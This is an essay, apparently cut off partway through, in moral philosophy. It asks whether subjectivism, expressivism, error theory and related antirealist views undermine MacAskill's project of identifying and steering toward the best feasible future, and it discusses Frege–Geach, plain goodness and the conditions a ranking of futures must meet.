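# Do Subjectivism and the Denial of Moral Facts Undermine the Search for the Best Future?

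## What is the search for the best future, and who denies moral facts?

The search for the best future is a project in moral philosophy that aims to work out which of the futures open to humanity would be best, and then to steer towards them. Moral realists hold that some things are better or worse independently of what anyone thinks or wants, and moral antirealists deny it. Their denial seems to leave the search with nothing to find, because it implies that there is no independent fact about which future is best. Whether it really undermines the search depends on what the searchers are looking for and which kind of antirealist is objecting.

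### The project

The philosopher William MacAskill (2025) gives a detailed recent version of the project in *Better Futures*, a series of essays written partly with Fin Moorhouse. He separates two ways to improve the long-run future: raising the chance that humanity avoids extinction or permanent disempowerment this century, which he calls Surviving, and raising the value of the future if humanity avoids such catastrophes, which he calls Flourishing. Most people who worry about the long term have worked on Surviving, but MacAskill thinks Flourishing deserves roughly as much effort.

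MacAskill illustrates his argument with hypothetical numbers. Suppose humanity has an 80% chance of survival, and a future in which it survives has on average 10% of the value of the best futures within reach. Removing every risk of catastrophe would raise the chance of survival by 20 percentage points, which in expectation adds 2% of the value of the best futures. Making the surviving futures as good as the best would add 72% (80% times 90%), or 36 times as much. MacAskill concedes that Flourishing may be much harder to influence, so he does not claim that it should come first.

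*No Easy Eutopia* (Moorhouse and MacAskill, 2025) defines a best feasible future as one that humanity would reach if things went exceptionally well, at the 99.99th percentile of how well they could go. A near-best future, or eutopia, has at least 90% of the value of a best feasible one, and a mostly-great future has at least 50%. Extinction counts as zero. These definitions assume that futures have values and that it makes sense to take percentages of them.

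The percentages come from comparing gambles, for example by asking whether it would be better to have some pleasant future for certain or a 50–50 chance of eutopia or near-term extinction. If the gamble is better, eutopia is more than twice as good as the pleasant future. Moorhouse and MacAskill accept that some reasonable moral views do not allow such measurements, because those views treat certain pairs of futures as incomparable or have no notion of impartial goodness. Where the method works, every number depends on judgements that one prospect is better than another. The definitions do not settle what "better" means, which is what realists and antirealists disagree about.

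With these terms in hand, Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that mostly-great futures are a narrow target. They describe a "common-sense utopia" in which a hundred billion people live at any time, wonderfully happy and free to do almost anything that does not harm others, with war gone and nature restored. Even this future could lose most of the value available. It might be far too small, or its inhabitants might act on a wrong theory of what makes a life go well and never notice. The conclusion has an uncomfortable consequence, which they spell out: one should hope for a 60–40 gamble between eutopia and extinction over the guarantee of many futures that seem wonderful. (They add that hoping for an outcome is different from having the right to choose it on everyone's behalf.)

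If the target is that narrow, people are unlikely to hit it by accident, so it matters what they aim at. *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), a later essay in the series from the research organisation Forethought, gives the example of Alice, who wants to do what is best. She might want to help the poor and believe that this is best, but carry on even if she learned that something else was better. In that case she promotes the good *de re*, "of the thing itself". Or she might want to do whatever is best, and be ready to change course on learning what it is. In that case she promotes the good *de dicto*, "of what is said". Similarly, one customer might ask for the manager because the manager is an old friend, while another has a complaint and wants whoever holds the post.

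Philosophers have often found the *de dicto* motive unattractive, even fetishistic, because they think a decent person cares about her friends and the poor, not about goodness as such. MacAskill acknowledges the complaint but argues that the motive is hard to do without because the best futures are a narrow target, and it would be a coincidence if people reached them while none of them was trying to. He also warns against committing to any particular vision now, because "we have almost no idea what the best feasible futures would look like". His nearer goal is a state of the world from which society could guide itself towards near-best outcomes, whatever those turn out to be.

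The project is a search because it aims at the best future without assuming what that future is. This also makes an antirealist's objection pressing, since aiming at the best future, whatever it is, seems to presuppose that there is a fact about which future is best. Someone who already knows what she wants can fight for it without any view about moral facts.

### The translation claim

MacAskill writes that the series does not require moral realism, which he defines as the view that there are objective facts about value, true independently of what anyone happens to think. People who don't believe in such facts can still care how the future goes, and worry that it will go against their values or the values they would have after careful reflection. He admits that his language often sounds realist, but he thinks antirealists can usually translate it. They can replace the "correct" moral view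 with "the preferences I'd have given some ideal reflective process".

The translation works quite well when applied sentence by sentence to the claims of the series. "We have almost no idea which futures are best" becomes "I have almost no idea which futures I would prefer after ideal reflection", which is probably true of most people. Alice's *de dicto* motive becomes a readiness to follow her reflective preferences, whatever they turn out to be.

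Still, the translation changes the meaning, because the realist's sentence is about one correct view that is the same for everybody, while the translated sentence refers to the speaker. Two antirealists who both ask which future is best may therefore be asking different questions. The translation also particularly suits antirealists who think that a person's idealised preferences determine what is better for her to aim at. Antirealists who think that moral claims are neither true nor false, or are all false, need another account of what they are doing when they join the search.

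MacAskill says in a footnote that a reader's sympathy for realism or antirealism might affect her conclusions about how hard the target is to hit and whether people will converge, meaning arrive at the same values after reflection under good conditions. He insists that antirealism does not make the whole discussion irrelevant. That seems right, but the caveat matters because his case for Flourishing depends on the target being narrow and on people not reaching it on their own. Someone with modest preferences might want good lives for herself, her family and her friends, and otherwise only that the future not be abject. If her preferences determine what is better relative to her, her target is wide, and many futures will hit it without help. Translating the argument into subjectivist terms could therefore keep every sentence meaningful but change which ones are true.

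### Six answers to one question

The differences between the views are easiest to see in an example. In one possible future, free people run their own lives, with the quarrels and disappointments that go with it. In another, a ruling class has bred or built servants who enjoy serving and never complain. The example is only partly fanciful. MacAskill expects that it will become possible to design digital minds that really enjoy their servitude, even though it might still be bad. Suppose Nadia says that the future of free people is better. What would make her right?

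A moral realist thinks that one of these futures is better, that they are equally good, or that they cannot be compared, and that Nadia's opinion does not affect which of these is true. Even if everyone alive came to favour the contented servants, everyone could be wrong. A realist need not favour freedom, and one who thinks that only happiness counts could prefer the future with the servants. Realists also disagree about what kind of fact makes one future better. Naturalists think it is a fact that fits within the world as science describes it, such as a fact about happiness, while non-naturalists think it is a further kind of fact.

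Simple subjectivism is the view that one outcome is better than another, relative to a person, if and only if that person now prefers it. Nadia prefers the free future, so it is better relative to her. If her neighbour prefers the future with servants, that future is better relative to him, and neither of them is mistaken.

For an idealising subjectivist, the preferences that matter are those of an improved Nadia, for instance one who knew all the relevant facts and had resolved the contradictions in her wishes. Nadia's present judgement can therefore be wrong by her own standard. For example, she might change her mind if she understood what the servants' lives were like from the inside. Philosophers dispute what the improvements should be and why Nadia should defer to her improved version.

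Expressivists think that calling something better expresses an attitude or a plan. The views so far all take it to describe a fact, but expressivists think it describes none, not even a fact about the speaker. A subjectivist takes Nadia to be reporting her preference, while an expressivist takes her to be voicing it, much as someone who boos a performance shows disapproval without describing his own psychology. A. J. Ayer gave an early and blunt version in the 1930s, on which telling a man that he acted wrongly in stealing money is saying, in a tone of disapproval, that he stole it. Simon Blackburn and others have since tried to show that people who merely express attitudes can still speak of moral truth and mistakes.

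The error theorist agrees with the realist that Nadia is trying to state an objective moral fact, but thinks she fails because there are no such facts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Anti-Realism* compares this position to atheism. The atheist accepts that believers mean to say something true about God, but thinks there is no God to make their claims true. The error theorist also thinks it untrue that the servants' future is better, or that the two futures are equally good, so his theory does not favour the servants. He may well prefer the free future himself and work for it.

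Finally, constructivists hold that moral truths are whatever follows from the standpoint of a valuing or rational agent. A constructivist might argue that Nadia cannot value her own projects without valuing the freedom to pursue them, and cannot consistently value only her own freedom. If the argument succeeds, the claim that the free future is better is true because of what valuing commits her to. Constructivists disagree about whether every agent's standpoint yields the same truths.

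Antirealism is easy to confuse with relativism and moral scepticism. Relativists hold that the truth of a moral claim varies with the person or group. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that a relativist can also be a realist, for example by believing that the universe objectively assigns different duties to different castes. Moral sceptics deny that anyone has moral knowledge. Error theorists are sceptics in this sense, but a subjectivist need not be, since Nadia may know what she prefers.

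### Why deny moral facts?

The best-known case against moral facts is J. L. Mackie's, from 1977. He noted that moral codes differ widely, and argued that different ways of life explain this better than the idea that most societies have misperceived objective values. He also thought objective values would have to be very strange, because they would have to direct and motivate anyone who recognised them, whatever that person wanted, and nothing else in nature does this. Finally, he questioned the link between moral and natural properties. Two things alike in every natural respect must be morally alike, and he asked how this could be so when no description of the natural facts entails a moral conclusion.

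Sayre-McCord (1986), in *The Many Moral Realisms*, sees a common strategy in Mackie's three arguments: Mackie tries to show that believing in moral facts requires doubtful assumptions and that we can explain moral judgement without such facts. Mackie concluded that moral claims are false, though earlier philosophers with similar worries more often concluded that they do not state facts at all. Realists reply that people can disagree about a question that has a true answer, as Mackie himself allowed, and Sayre-McCord doubts that a realist has to believe in values with a built-in power to motivate people.

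None of these arguments is specifically about the future, so if they succeed, they count as much against there being a fact that slavery was bad as against there being a fact that one distant future is better than another.

### Why some philosophers call subjectivism realism

Books differ on whether subjectivists count as moral realists because realism has two parts, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls existence and independence. Error theorists and expressivists deny that moral facts exist, while subjectivists typically accept that they exist but deny that they are independent of us.

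Subjectivists think that "better" works like "worth $1,000" in a description of a diamond. The diamond is made of carbon whatever anyone thinks. It can also be true that the diamond is worth $1,000, but only because of how people value it. If everyone came to think it worth less, it would be worth less.

Sayre-McCord thinks this is enough for realism. He defines a realist about any subject as someone who accepts that claims about it are literally true or false, and that some of them are true. He deliberately doesn't require the facts to be independent of minds, because psychological facts depend on minds and someone who believes in them can still be a realist about psychology. A subjectivist is a moral realist by this definition, since it is sometimes true that a person prefers one outcome to another. Other philosophers use both senses of the word, calling realism "minimal" without the independence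 requirement and "robust" with it. MacAskill notes that subjectivism is a "non-robust" realism on some definitions.

The choice of label does not change what a subjectivist believes, but the robust sense is the useful one for the search for the best future. The worry was that there is nothing independent of our preferences to find. Subjectivists agree that there isn't, so they count as antirealists here.

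### How many philosophers are antirealists

Bourget and Chalmers collected the views of 1,785 English-speaking philosophers from around the world for *The 2020 PhilPapers Survey*. According to PhilPapers' *Survey Results*, 1,719 of them answered the question on moral realism: 62.07% accepted or leaned towards realism and 26.12% towards antirealism, while 12.68% gave another answer.

The survey also asked a smaller group a more detailed question. Of the 1,024 respondents, 31.64% accepted or leaned towards naturalist realism, 26.56% towards non-naturalism, 20.80% towards constructivism, 10.64% towards expressivism and 5.27% towards error theory, while 17.87% answered "other". The figures add up to more than 100% because respondents could endorse several answers. Subjectivism was not an option, so we can't use the survey to estimate how many philosophers hold the view that MacAskill's translation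 fits best. Some of the constructivists probably called themselves realists on the simpler question. Among people who picked a single answer, about 30% chose constructivism, expressivism or error theory, compared with 26% for antirealism on the simpler question, though the two groups of respondents were not the same.

Among people drawn to projects like MacAskill's, antirealists may instead outnumber realists. Effective altruists try to find the most effective ways of doing good, and many of them work on the long-run future. *Informal poll on moral realism among EAs at EAG Bay Area* reports that two people asked about 50 attendees at one of the movement's conferences whether they were moral realists. Antirealists outnumbered realists by roughly two to one. The poll is weak evidence about the movement as a whole, but it shows that antirealists who want the future to go as well as possible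 exist and are fairly common.

### What the search seems to need

Five things seem necessary if such a person is to join the search without confusion:

1. A ranking. "Best" has no meaning unless some futures are better than others.
2. A top to the ranking, or at least a high region to aim at. The 99.99th-percentile definition makes this easier to satisfy, since it requires a very high place in the order and no absolute maximum.
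3. The possibility of error. If whatever Nadia now thinks best is best, she has nothing to find out.
4. A standard that people share. Those who steer together but measure "best" differently are heading for different places.
5. A reason to care. Someone who learns which future is best has to have some reason to bring it about.

Realism supplies only two of the five: it allows for moral error, and it gives everyone the same standard. A realist may still think that the true ranking has gaps, or that for every good future there is a better one. Many realists also hold that a person can believe a moral truth and not be moved by it. So an antirealist who has trouble with gaps, the lack of a best future, or motivation may share that trouble with the realist.

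## Can one rank futures without moral facts?

Anyone who has preferences can put futures in order, whether or not there are moral facts. But antirealists disagree about whether such an order ranks futures from worse to better, because they disagree about what "better" means.

A more extreme version of Nadia's example compares two futures. In future A, free people run their own lives. In future B, an earlier generation has altered all its descendants to love servitude, and they serve in a hierarchy where even those at the top are not free. Nadia says A is better. Her neighbour Omar says B is better because everyone in it is content. According to a moral realist, they disagree about a single fact, so at most one of them is right.

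### Simple subjectivism

According to simple subjectivism, Nadia and Omar are each describing their own preferences, so their sentences don't contradict each other, just as one person's "I'm cold" doesn't contradict another's "I'm not".

This seems to leave out the disagreement between Omar and Nadia. Charles Stevenson, an American philosopher who wrote on the subject from the 1930s, gave the standard account of how people can disagree without moral facts. Suppose two people plan to dine together, and one wants a restaurant with music while the other wants quiet. They disagree even if neither has said anything false, because they can't both have their way. Stevenson called this disagreement in attitude, rather than disagreement in belief. He thought the two usually go together, so people can often settle a moral argument by settling the facts. Omar's preference, for instance, may rest on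 a belief that free people are mostly miserable. If he and Nadia agreed on every fact and still wanted different futures, reasoning might not bring them any closer. A moral realist can reach the same stalemate in practice, but she will say that somebody is mistaken.

The ranking also depends on which of Nadia's preferences count, since most of them concern Nadia herself. According to Forethought's essay on convergence, each person wants to avoid starving much more than she wants people in general to avoid it. If all her preferences count, a large enough bribe could make Nadia prefer B, and B would then be better relative to her, though few people would call that a moral ranking.

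People can have selfish preferences even about remote, rich futures. Forethought imagines people who want to own galaxies as collector's items, or to see ever more shrines to their own image while knowing that the shrines benefit nobody else. A subjectivist who wants a moral ranking has to set such preferences aside and count only what Nadia wants for the world apart from her own place in it. Someone who wants nothing of that kind has no moral ranking of distant futures, and a simple subjectivist can't tell her that she is missing anything.

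Impartiality may not be enough to make a preference moral either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philippa Foot* describes a man who thinks he has a duty to clasp his hands three times an hour. Foot, an English philosopher, argued that a person must stand in the right relation to a suitable object before he can genuinely judge it good, and hand-clasping doesn't qualify without some special background. If she is right, a preference for futures with more hand-clasping is just strange. The subjectivist can agree that it isn't moral and still say that it ranks futures for anyone who has it.

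### Futures that make people like them

Omar's argument for B is that its people like it. Whether a subjectivist has to accept this argument depends on whose preferences determine the ranking.

Suppose first that Nadia ranks A and B by her present preferences. She dislikes servitude, and she may also dislike that B's people love it. The engineers who alter B's people change what she is judging but not her standard, so B does not rise in her ranking unless she cares more about contentment than about freedom.

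Suppose instead that she ranks futures A and B by how well each satisfies the preferences of the people who live in it. Anyone who controls what people want can then raise a future's score, without improving anything else in it, by making them want what they are going to get.

Philosophers have studied the same choice of standard within a single life. In *What Will Be Best for Me?*, Baumann (2018) describes Simone, who is deciding whether to have a child and will strongly prefer whichever option she chooses. Baumann argues that her present preferences can't settle the choice, because she is choosing on behalf of her future self. Each option is then best by the preferences it would produce, and there may be no fact about what she ought to do.

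Baumann doubts that we can break the tie by asking in which life Simone would get more of what she wants overall. The usual way to measure this gives 1 to the option a person most prefers, 0 to the one she least prefers, and intermediate numbers to the rest. These scores are relative to a range of options, which may differ between the two possible Simones. The problem is worse for B, because its engineers could guarantee a score of 1 by deciding what goes at the top of the scale. If scores from different futures can't be compared, ranking each future by its own preferences favours neither A nor B.

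Baumann sets moral questions aside and asks only what is best for Simone. Nadia isn't choosing on behalf of a future self, so his argument does not show that she should ignore her present preferences. A case in Pettigrew's *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2018) suggests that present preferences should sometimes count even when one is choosing for a future self. Deborah has a virus, and a child she conceived now would very probably develop an aggressive cancer at around forty. If she waits three months, there is no risk. Yet if she conceives now, she will probably come to love that child too much to swap it for the healthy one she could have had. Judged by the preferences each choice would produce, conceiving now looks fine, but most people would tell her to wait.

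Pettigrew proposes combining the values of a person's past, present and future selves in a weighted average. One can apply a simplified version to whole populations. Suppose that present people give A a score of 1 and B a score of 0. The people of A, who have quarrels and disappointments, give their own future 0.7, and the people of B give theirs 1. If present preferences have weight *w* and the preferences of each future's inhabitants have weight 1 − *w*, then A scores *w* + 0.7(1 − *w*) and B scores 1 − *w*. A scores higher when *w* is above about 0.23. The calculation assumes that the scores are comparable, which Baumann doubts. Even when A scores higher, engineering the preferences of B's people has still raised B's score.

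Ranking by present preferences avoids this but may seem parochial. Few people today would want their eighteenth-century ancestors' tastes to determine how good the present is. The subjectivist can reply that present preferences can take later ones into account. Nadia may want people in the future to live by values they have reached freely, even if she would find those values odd. She would then prefer a society whose values have drifted to one whose values somebody designed. This ranking still depends on her preference, which Omar may not share.

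Some realists face this problem too. They think that a person's life goes well to the extent that she gets what she wants, and that the best future is the one in which lives go best. They must explain why B isn't excellent, and they can't do so by appealing to moral facts, because on their theory those facts favour B.

### Expressivism

Expressivists differ over what Nadia expresses when she calls A better. The philosopher Simon Blackburn holds that she voices an attitude she is prepared to stand by and urge others to share. Allan Gibbard, also a philosopher, holds that she expresses something like a plan, which covers even cases she will never face, such as what to prefer if she were in Omar's position. On both views, no separate fact makes her sentence acceptable. She defends it by appealing to other things she and Omar both care about, and he accepts it by coming to share the attitude.

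Expressivists therefore adopt Stevenson's account of disagreement, which fits their view better than it fits subjectivism. Subjectivists have to say that Nadia and Omar want conflicting things even though their statements don't conflict. Expressivists hold that the function of those statements is to express the conflicting attitudes.

The expressivist can also say that A would be better even if everybody loved servitude. Blackburn reads such sentences as expressing a further attitude, though they sound like claims about a standard independent of all attitudes. When Nadia says this, she is expressing her opposition to a world in which everyone loves servitude. Like the subjectivist who ranks by present preferences, she judges the altered people by the values she has now.

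Some people who hold this kind of view have built complete rankings. In his half of *Utilitarianism For and Against*, J. J. C. Smart allows that clear-headed people may disagree about their "ultimate moral preferences". He then sets out a form of utilitarianism, in which an action's consequences determine whether it is right or wrong, and addresses readers whose preferences are benevolent enough to find it attractive.

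### Reasoning about futures: the Frege–Geach problem

Anyone who searches for the best future has to reason about it, and expressivists have trouble explaining how such reasoning works. Consider a short inference:

1. A is better than B.
2. If A is better than B, then a law that lets people engineer willing servants makes the future worse.
3. So a law that lets people engineer willing servants makes the future worse.

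The inference is plainly valid. Nadia expresses a preference for A in the first line but not in the second, since Omar can accept the second line while preferring B. But if the meaning of "A is better than B" is the preference it expresses, the words seem to mean different things in the two lines. The conclusion then no longer follows, just as a premise about river banks doesn't support a conclusion about financial banks.

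Philosophers call this the Frege–Geach problem, after the logician Gottlob Frege and the philosopher Peter Geach. Schroeder (2012), in *Frege–Geach problem*, explains why it is fundamental. The usual theories explain the meaning of a complex sentence by what its parts are about, or by what would make them true. But on Ayer's view "wrong" works more like "dammit" than like "common", so an expressivist needs another way to explain the meaning of complex sentences that contain it.

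R. M. Hare, who thought that moral sentences work much like commands, was optimistic. As Schroeder recounts elsewhere, Hare pointed out that commands can be complex and stand in logical relations to one another. He also replied to an early version of the objection by saying that a complex sentence need not do what its parts do. That is true, since someone who says "if it rains, the match is off" isn't asserting that it will rain. But moral sentences can go in places where commands can't. "A is better than B" can come right after "if", but a command can't, which is why "if the war ends, disarm" makes sense and "if disarm, the war ends" doesn't.

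Later replies try to say what state of mind the whole conditional expresses. *The Frege-Geach Problem* (Woods 2017) surveys four families of such replies. Blackburn first proposed that the conditional expresses an attitude towards other attitudes. On this view, Nadia disapproves of preferring A to B without also opposing the law. If she then prefers A and does not oppose the law, she has an attitude she disapproves of. Critics answered that she would then be failing to live up to her own standards, which is different from contradicting herself. Blackburn later said that a person who accepts the conditional is "tied to a tree" of options, so she must either give up the preference for A or oppose the law. This looks more like logic, but expressivists still have to explain why being tied in this way is a matter of consistency.

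Gibbard's solution has more formal power. He considers every combination of a complete opinion about the facts with a complete plan for what to do and prefer. "A is better than B" rules out every combination whose plan doesn't prefer A to B. The conditional rules out those that prefer A to B without also counting the law as making things worse. Any combination allowed by both premises also fits the conclusion, so the inference is valid. Logicians use the same technique for factual sentences, but with possible worlds alone, to which Gibbard adds plans.

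What Gibbard's method takes for granted is that for every moral sentence there is a state of mind that conflicts with it. The word "not" shows why this needs an argument. Compare three descriptions:

- Nadia doesn't think that A is better than B.
- Nadia thinks that A is not better than B.
- Nadia thinks that B is better than A.

An expressivist can easily describe the first Nadia, who lacks a preference for A, and the last, who prefers B. The middle Nadia is harder to describe. She may think the two futures are equally good, so she need not prefer B, or she may think they can't be compared, so she need not be indifferent. No single preference between A and B matches what she thinks.

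One could invent an attitude for her, such as tolerating the refusal to prefer A. The Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of Schroeder's *Being For* explains why he objects to this kind of move. Believing something and believing its opposite are inconsistent in a familiar way, because they involve the same attitude towards incompatible contents. But disapproving of stealing and tolerating it are different attitudes towards the same content, and it is unclear why they should be inconsistent at all. Schroeder therefore analyses all moral judgements in terms of a single attitude, being for something. On his analysis, adapted to rankings, "A is better than B" expresses being for preferring A to B, and "A is not better than B" expresses being for not preferring A to B. These judgements are inconsistent in the familiar way, because "not" now applies to what one is for.

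*Why the Negation Problem Is Not a Problem* offers another response. It attributes the problem to a hidden structure in "required", "permitted" and "forbidden", and argues that "good", at least in some contexts, lacks this structure and so avoids the problem. It is less clear whether "better" also avoids it, because someone who denies that one future is better than another might think that the two are equally good, that they can't be compared, or that the other is better.

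These replies partly succeed. Schroeder's method gives a workable logic for purely moral sentences, but he concluded that the drawbacks of extending it to sentences that mix moral and factual claims are too great. Searchers need mixed sentences most of all, such as "if the servants are conscious, A is better". The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ethical Expressivism* treats Geach's worry as one symptom of a deeper problem, the Continuity Problem, and discusses a turn to hybrid views. On a typical hybrid view, Nadia's sentence expresses both a belief and an attitude, and the belief can explain the sentence's logical relations. Philosophers disagree about how much of expressivism remains in such a view.

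If every reply to the Frege–Geach problem failed, expressivists would have the wrong theory of what "better" means. Nadia would still prefer A, and she could still reason in subjectivist terms about what her preferences require. Realists don't face the problem, so it is a disadvantage of expressivism, but it doesn't stop antirealists in general from ranking futures.

### Error theory

According to an error theorist such as Mackie, neither Nadia's sentence nor Omar's is true. Their claims conflict like those of two astrologers who disagree about how Mars will affect events. But Nadia and Omar also want different futures, and that disagreement in attitude is real even if neither sentence is true.

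An error theorist can stop calling one future "better" than another and still prefer it. A man who stops believing in sacred groves may still love a particular wood and try to save it. Similarly, Nadia can conclude that A isn't objectively better and still prefer it, rank other futures, and work toward those she ranks highest. Some people might care less once they lost the belief, but that would be a change in their psychology that the theory doesn't require.

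Error theorists disagree about what to do with moral language. Abolitionists would abandon it, as people have mostly abandoned talk of witches. Nadia would then say what she wants and why, but would no longer claim that Omar is wrong to want something else.

Others would keep it. Richard Joyce has suggested treating morality as a useful fiction, and Jonas Olson thinks people can keep their moral beliefs in everyday life while rejecting them when doing philosophy. The fiction may work well for promises and theft, where nearly everyone already knows the rules. It helps less with distant futures, because it includes no settled view of which is best. Someone would have to add one, and that person's preferences would then decide the ranking.

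A third proposal is to replace moral claims with claims that can be true. Nadia could say "I prefer A", or say what she thinks she would prefer after reflection. For a subjectivist, MacAskill's translation gives the meaning that sentences about the best future always had, whereas an error theorist has to treat it as a new sentence that serves some of the same purposes. These replacement claims are enough to rank futures, and Mackie seems to have had something similar in mind. He subtitled his book *Inventing Right and Wrong*, and after arguing that there are no objective values, he spent much of it on what morality people should adopt.

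### Quietism

Sepielli (2022) thinks that giving up every ethical belief would be unwise, and that none of the arguments so far gives anyone a reason to do it. He defends quietism, the view that only things that matter ethically in their own right, such as pain and freedom, bear on ethical questions. Theories about the nature of moral properties or what moral words refer to don't matter in this way, so they can neither support nor undermine Nadia's judgement.

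Sepielli's argument starts from disputes that look empty. William James described people arguing about whether a man who chases a squirrel round a tree also goes round the squirrel, and Karen Bennett imagines an argument about whether a sour-apple drink in a martini glass is a martini. The people arguing may agree on what happened or what is in the glass, so the answer adds nothing to anyone's picture of the world. Sepielli thinks pure ethical disputes are similar. Nadia and Omar could agree about everything that happens in A and B and still disagree about which is better.

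Nobody loses anything by accepting either answer about the squirrel. Ethical conclusions, by contrast, influence what people do and feel, and so affect whether they do the right things for the right reasons. Sepielli concludes that ethical questions have right answers, even though ethical beliefs of this kind do not represent the world. He excepts some ethical questions, such as whether one rescuer's bad character helps to explain why a rescue party failed. On his view, the ethical value of holding that A is better makes it correct to hold it.

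This appears circular, since Sepielli uses claims about value to explain how claims about value can be correct. He accepts that his explanation ends with claims about value and replies that every explanation ends somewhere. As a pragmatist, he judges all beliefs, including scientific ones, by the value of holding them, so he doesn't think he is making an exception for ethics. He thinks expressivists and error theorists are wrong to begin by asking how moral language relates to the world.

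If Sepielli is right, denying that moral facts are part of the world can't harm the search. But antirealists can't easily rely on his view, because he thinks that some ethical answers are correct independently of anyone's opinion. That makes him a realist in the sense that matters for the search, though without the metaphysics. An error theorist is also likely to object to inferring that a belief is true because it is good to hold. Sepielli gives ethical truth a lightweight meaning that makes this inference legitimate, but to someone who wanted to know whether A really is better, he may seem to have answered a different question.

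### Does "a better world" make sense?

All these views assume that one can sensibly call a whole future better, without saying better for whom or as what. Some philosophers deny this.

Geach's *Good and Evil* (1956) gives the classic argument that nothing is simply good, and that there are only good cars, good knives and good human acts. "Good" works differently from "red". If one person sees that a distant object is red, and a colour-blind friend with sharper eyes sees that it is a car, together they can work out that it is a red car. Nobody could work out that something is a good car by combining "it is good" with "it is a car". "Good" is more like "big". What counts as big depends on the kind of thing in question, so a big flea isn't a big animal. Geach thought "event" was too empty a word to set a standard, so it makes no sense to ask whether Caesar's murder was a good or bad event, although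 it was certainly a bad thing to happen to a living organism.

In *Goodness and Advice*, Thomson (1999) similarly argues that consequentialists, who hold that people ought to do whatever makes the world best, have no coherent idea of "best" to work with. On her view, things are good only in some way, such as being good for Alfred or good for making cheesecake. If goodness were a single property, one could sensibly ask whether St Francis was better than chocolate. Likewise, if my team beats yours in the final and I say "that's good" while you say "that's bad", there is no question of which of us is right.

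Foot made a related argument in "Utilitarianism and the Virtues" (1985). She was wary of assuming that the question "How good is this state of affairs?" makes sense. Voorhoeve explains that she returned the phrase "a good state of affairs" to its everyday use, which is to describe what a benevolent person should want. Outside that use, a ranking of whole futures may not measure anything.

This objection doesn't depend on denying moral facts. Thomson thinks that people can often find out whether a pen is good or whether hot lemonade would be good for a sore throat. She expects the supposed gap between facts and values to look much less forbidding once philosophers stop asking what is plain good. Nieswandt (2018), in *Peter Geach's Ethics*, notes that Geach's argument led him to reject both non-natural realism and expressivism. The objection threatens realists more than subjectivists, because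 realists need some worlds to be better than others independently of anyone's preferences. A subjectivist can say that by "a better world" Nadia means one that she prefers, and Geach's argument about grammar gives no reason to doubt that she can prefer one world to another.

Realists can reply that "good" may have more than one use, as "famous" does. A stamp collector may be famous only among stamp collectors, while Muhammad Ali is simply famous. *In defence of good simpliciter* (Cosker-Rowland 2015) argues that people do use "good" without qualification. Someone who says it is good that the Nazis lost the war doesn't just mean that it was good for a large number of people. Philosophers also argue over whether equality has value beyond its benefits to anyone, and if Geach were right, their argument would be meaningless or they would be talking past each other. It isn't always clearer what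 makes something good of its kind either, since people disagree about what makes a good person or a good film. On Cosker-Rowland's account, to call something good without qualification is to call it desirable for its own sake. Subjectivists, constructivists and realists can all say this while disagreeing about what makes it desirable.

In *Is anything just plain good?*, Almotahari and Hosein (2014) try to rebuild the objection so that it can't be answered by pointing to a second use of "good". They argue that if there were a property of plain goodness, we could think about it and so express it by saying "pleasure is good". We could then also express it in phrases of the form "a good so-and-so", just as "red" means the same in "a red car" as in "the car is red". But "good" never expresses such a property in those phrases, so there is no such property. They add that "a good possible world"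 doesn't help, because being good as a possible world is as hard to understand as being famous as an object.

Byrne (2016) rejects the assumption that an adjective used on its own must be able to keep the same meaning in front of a noun. If he is right, the repair fails, and anyone who wants to reject plain goodness needs a different reason. Geach's own usage also gives some support to those searching for the best future. In the last note of his paper, he says that one should expect a good world from a good Creator, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that only nouns with more descriptive content than "event" can set a standard.

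Even if the critics were right, a realist could still rank futures by how good they are for people. Almotahari and Hosein allow that this might make sense if one adds up gains and losses, but they doubt that such a ranking has the same authority over what people ought to do. It might be better for a group on a lifeboat if one person let the others eat him, but it doesn't follow that he must. Such a ranking also works best when the same people exist in each future. The people in A and B are different people, as Deborah's two possible children are, so moving from B to A may not be better for anyone in particular.

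## When do preferences single out a best future?

Nadia prefers future A to future B, but that one preference isn't enough to single out a best future. Her preferences have to rank all the futures, and the ranking has to have a top. If she also wants to say, as MacAskill does, that one future has half the value of another, her preferences have to determine how far apart the futures are in value as well as their order.

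These mathematical conditions apply to any ranking, whatever its source. Economists usually apply them to one person's preferences, while Moorhouse and MacAskill apply them to impartial betterness.

### An order

Let X ≽ Y mean that X is at least as good as Y. For a subjectivist, this means that Nadia likes X at least as much as Y. If X ≽ Y but not Y ≽ X, then X is better (X ≻ Y). If both hold, the two are equally good (X ∼ Y). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) gives two conditions for an order without gaps or loops:

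- Completeness: for any X and Y, either X ≽ Y or Y ≽ X. Any two futures compare, even if the result is a tie.
- Transitivity: if X ≽ Y and Y ≽ Z, then X ≽ Z.

When there are finitely many futures, a ranking satisfies both conditions if and only if one can number the futures so that better ones get higher numbers and equally good ones get the same number. Only the order of the numbers matters, so 1, 2 and 3 represent the same ranking as 1, 2 and 1,000.

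### A top

A future is best if it is at least as good as every other, and maximal if no other is better. The best and maximal futures are the same in a complete ranking, but they can differ if some futures cannot be ranked against each other. Andersson and Herlitz (2022), in *Value Incommensurability*, illustrate this with fruit. Suppose a pear is better than an orange, but an apple is neither better nor worse than either of them, nor equally good. Then no fruit is best, because neither the apple nor the pear is at least as good as the other. Both are maximal, though, and the economist Amartya Sen proposed that rationality requires only choosing a maximal option.

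A complete and transitive ranking of finitely many futures always has at least one best future. Several may tie for best, but this is harmless because Nadia can aim at any of them. If the ranking is incomplete or intransitive, or if there are infinitely many futures, there may be no best one.

Preferences can fail to single out a best future because they form a cycle. Suppose Nadia prefers X to Y because X is freer, Y to Z because Y is safer, and Z to X because Z is more beautiful. Whichever future she picks, she prefers another, so none is best or even maximal. The philosopher Larry Temkin has argued that rankings can be cyclic when different features matter in different comparisons. John Broome, another philosopher, replies that transitivity is part of what "better" means, because how desirable a fully described option is can't depend on what one compares it with. If Broome is right, Nadia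 has no betterness ranking of these futures while her preferences are cyclic.

There may also be no best future because the top two can't be compared. Nadia may prefer two futures to all others: Garden, in which a modest population lives on a restored Earth, and Voyage, in which a great civilisation spreads across the galaxies. If she can't rank them against each other, even as equals, then both are maximal and neither is best, as with the apple and the pear.

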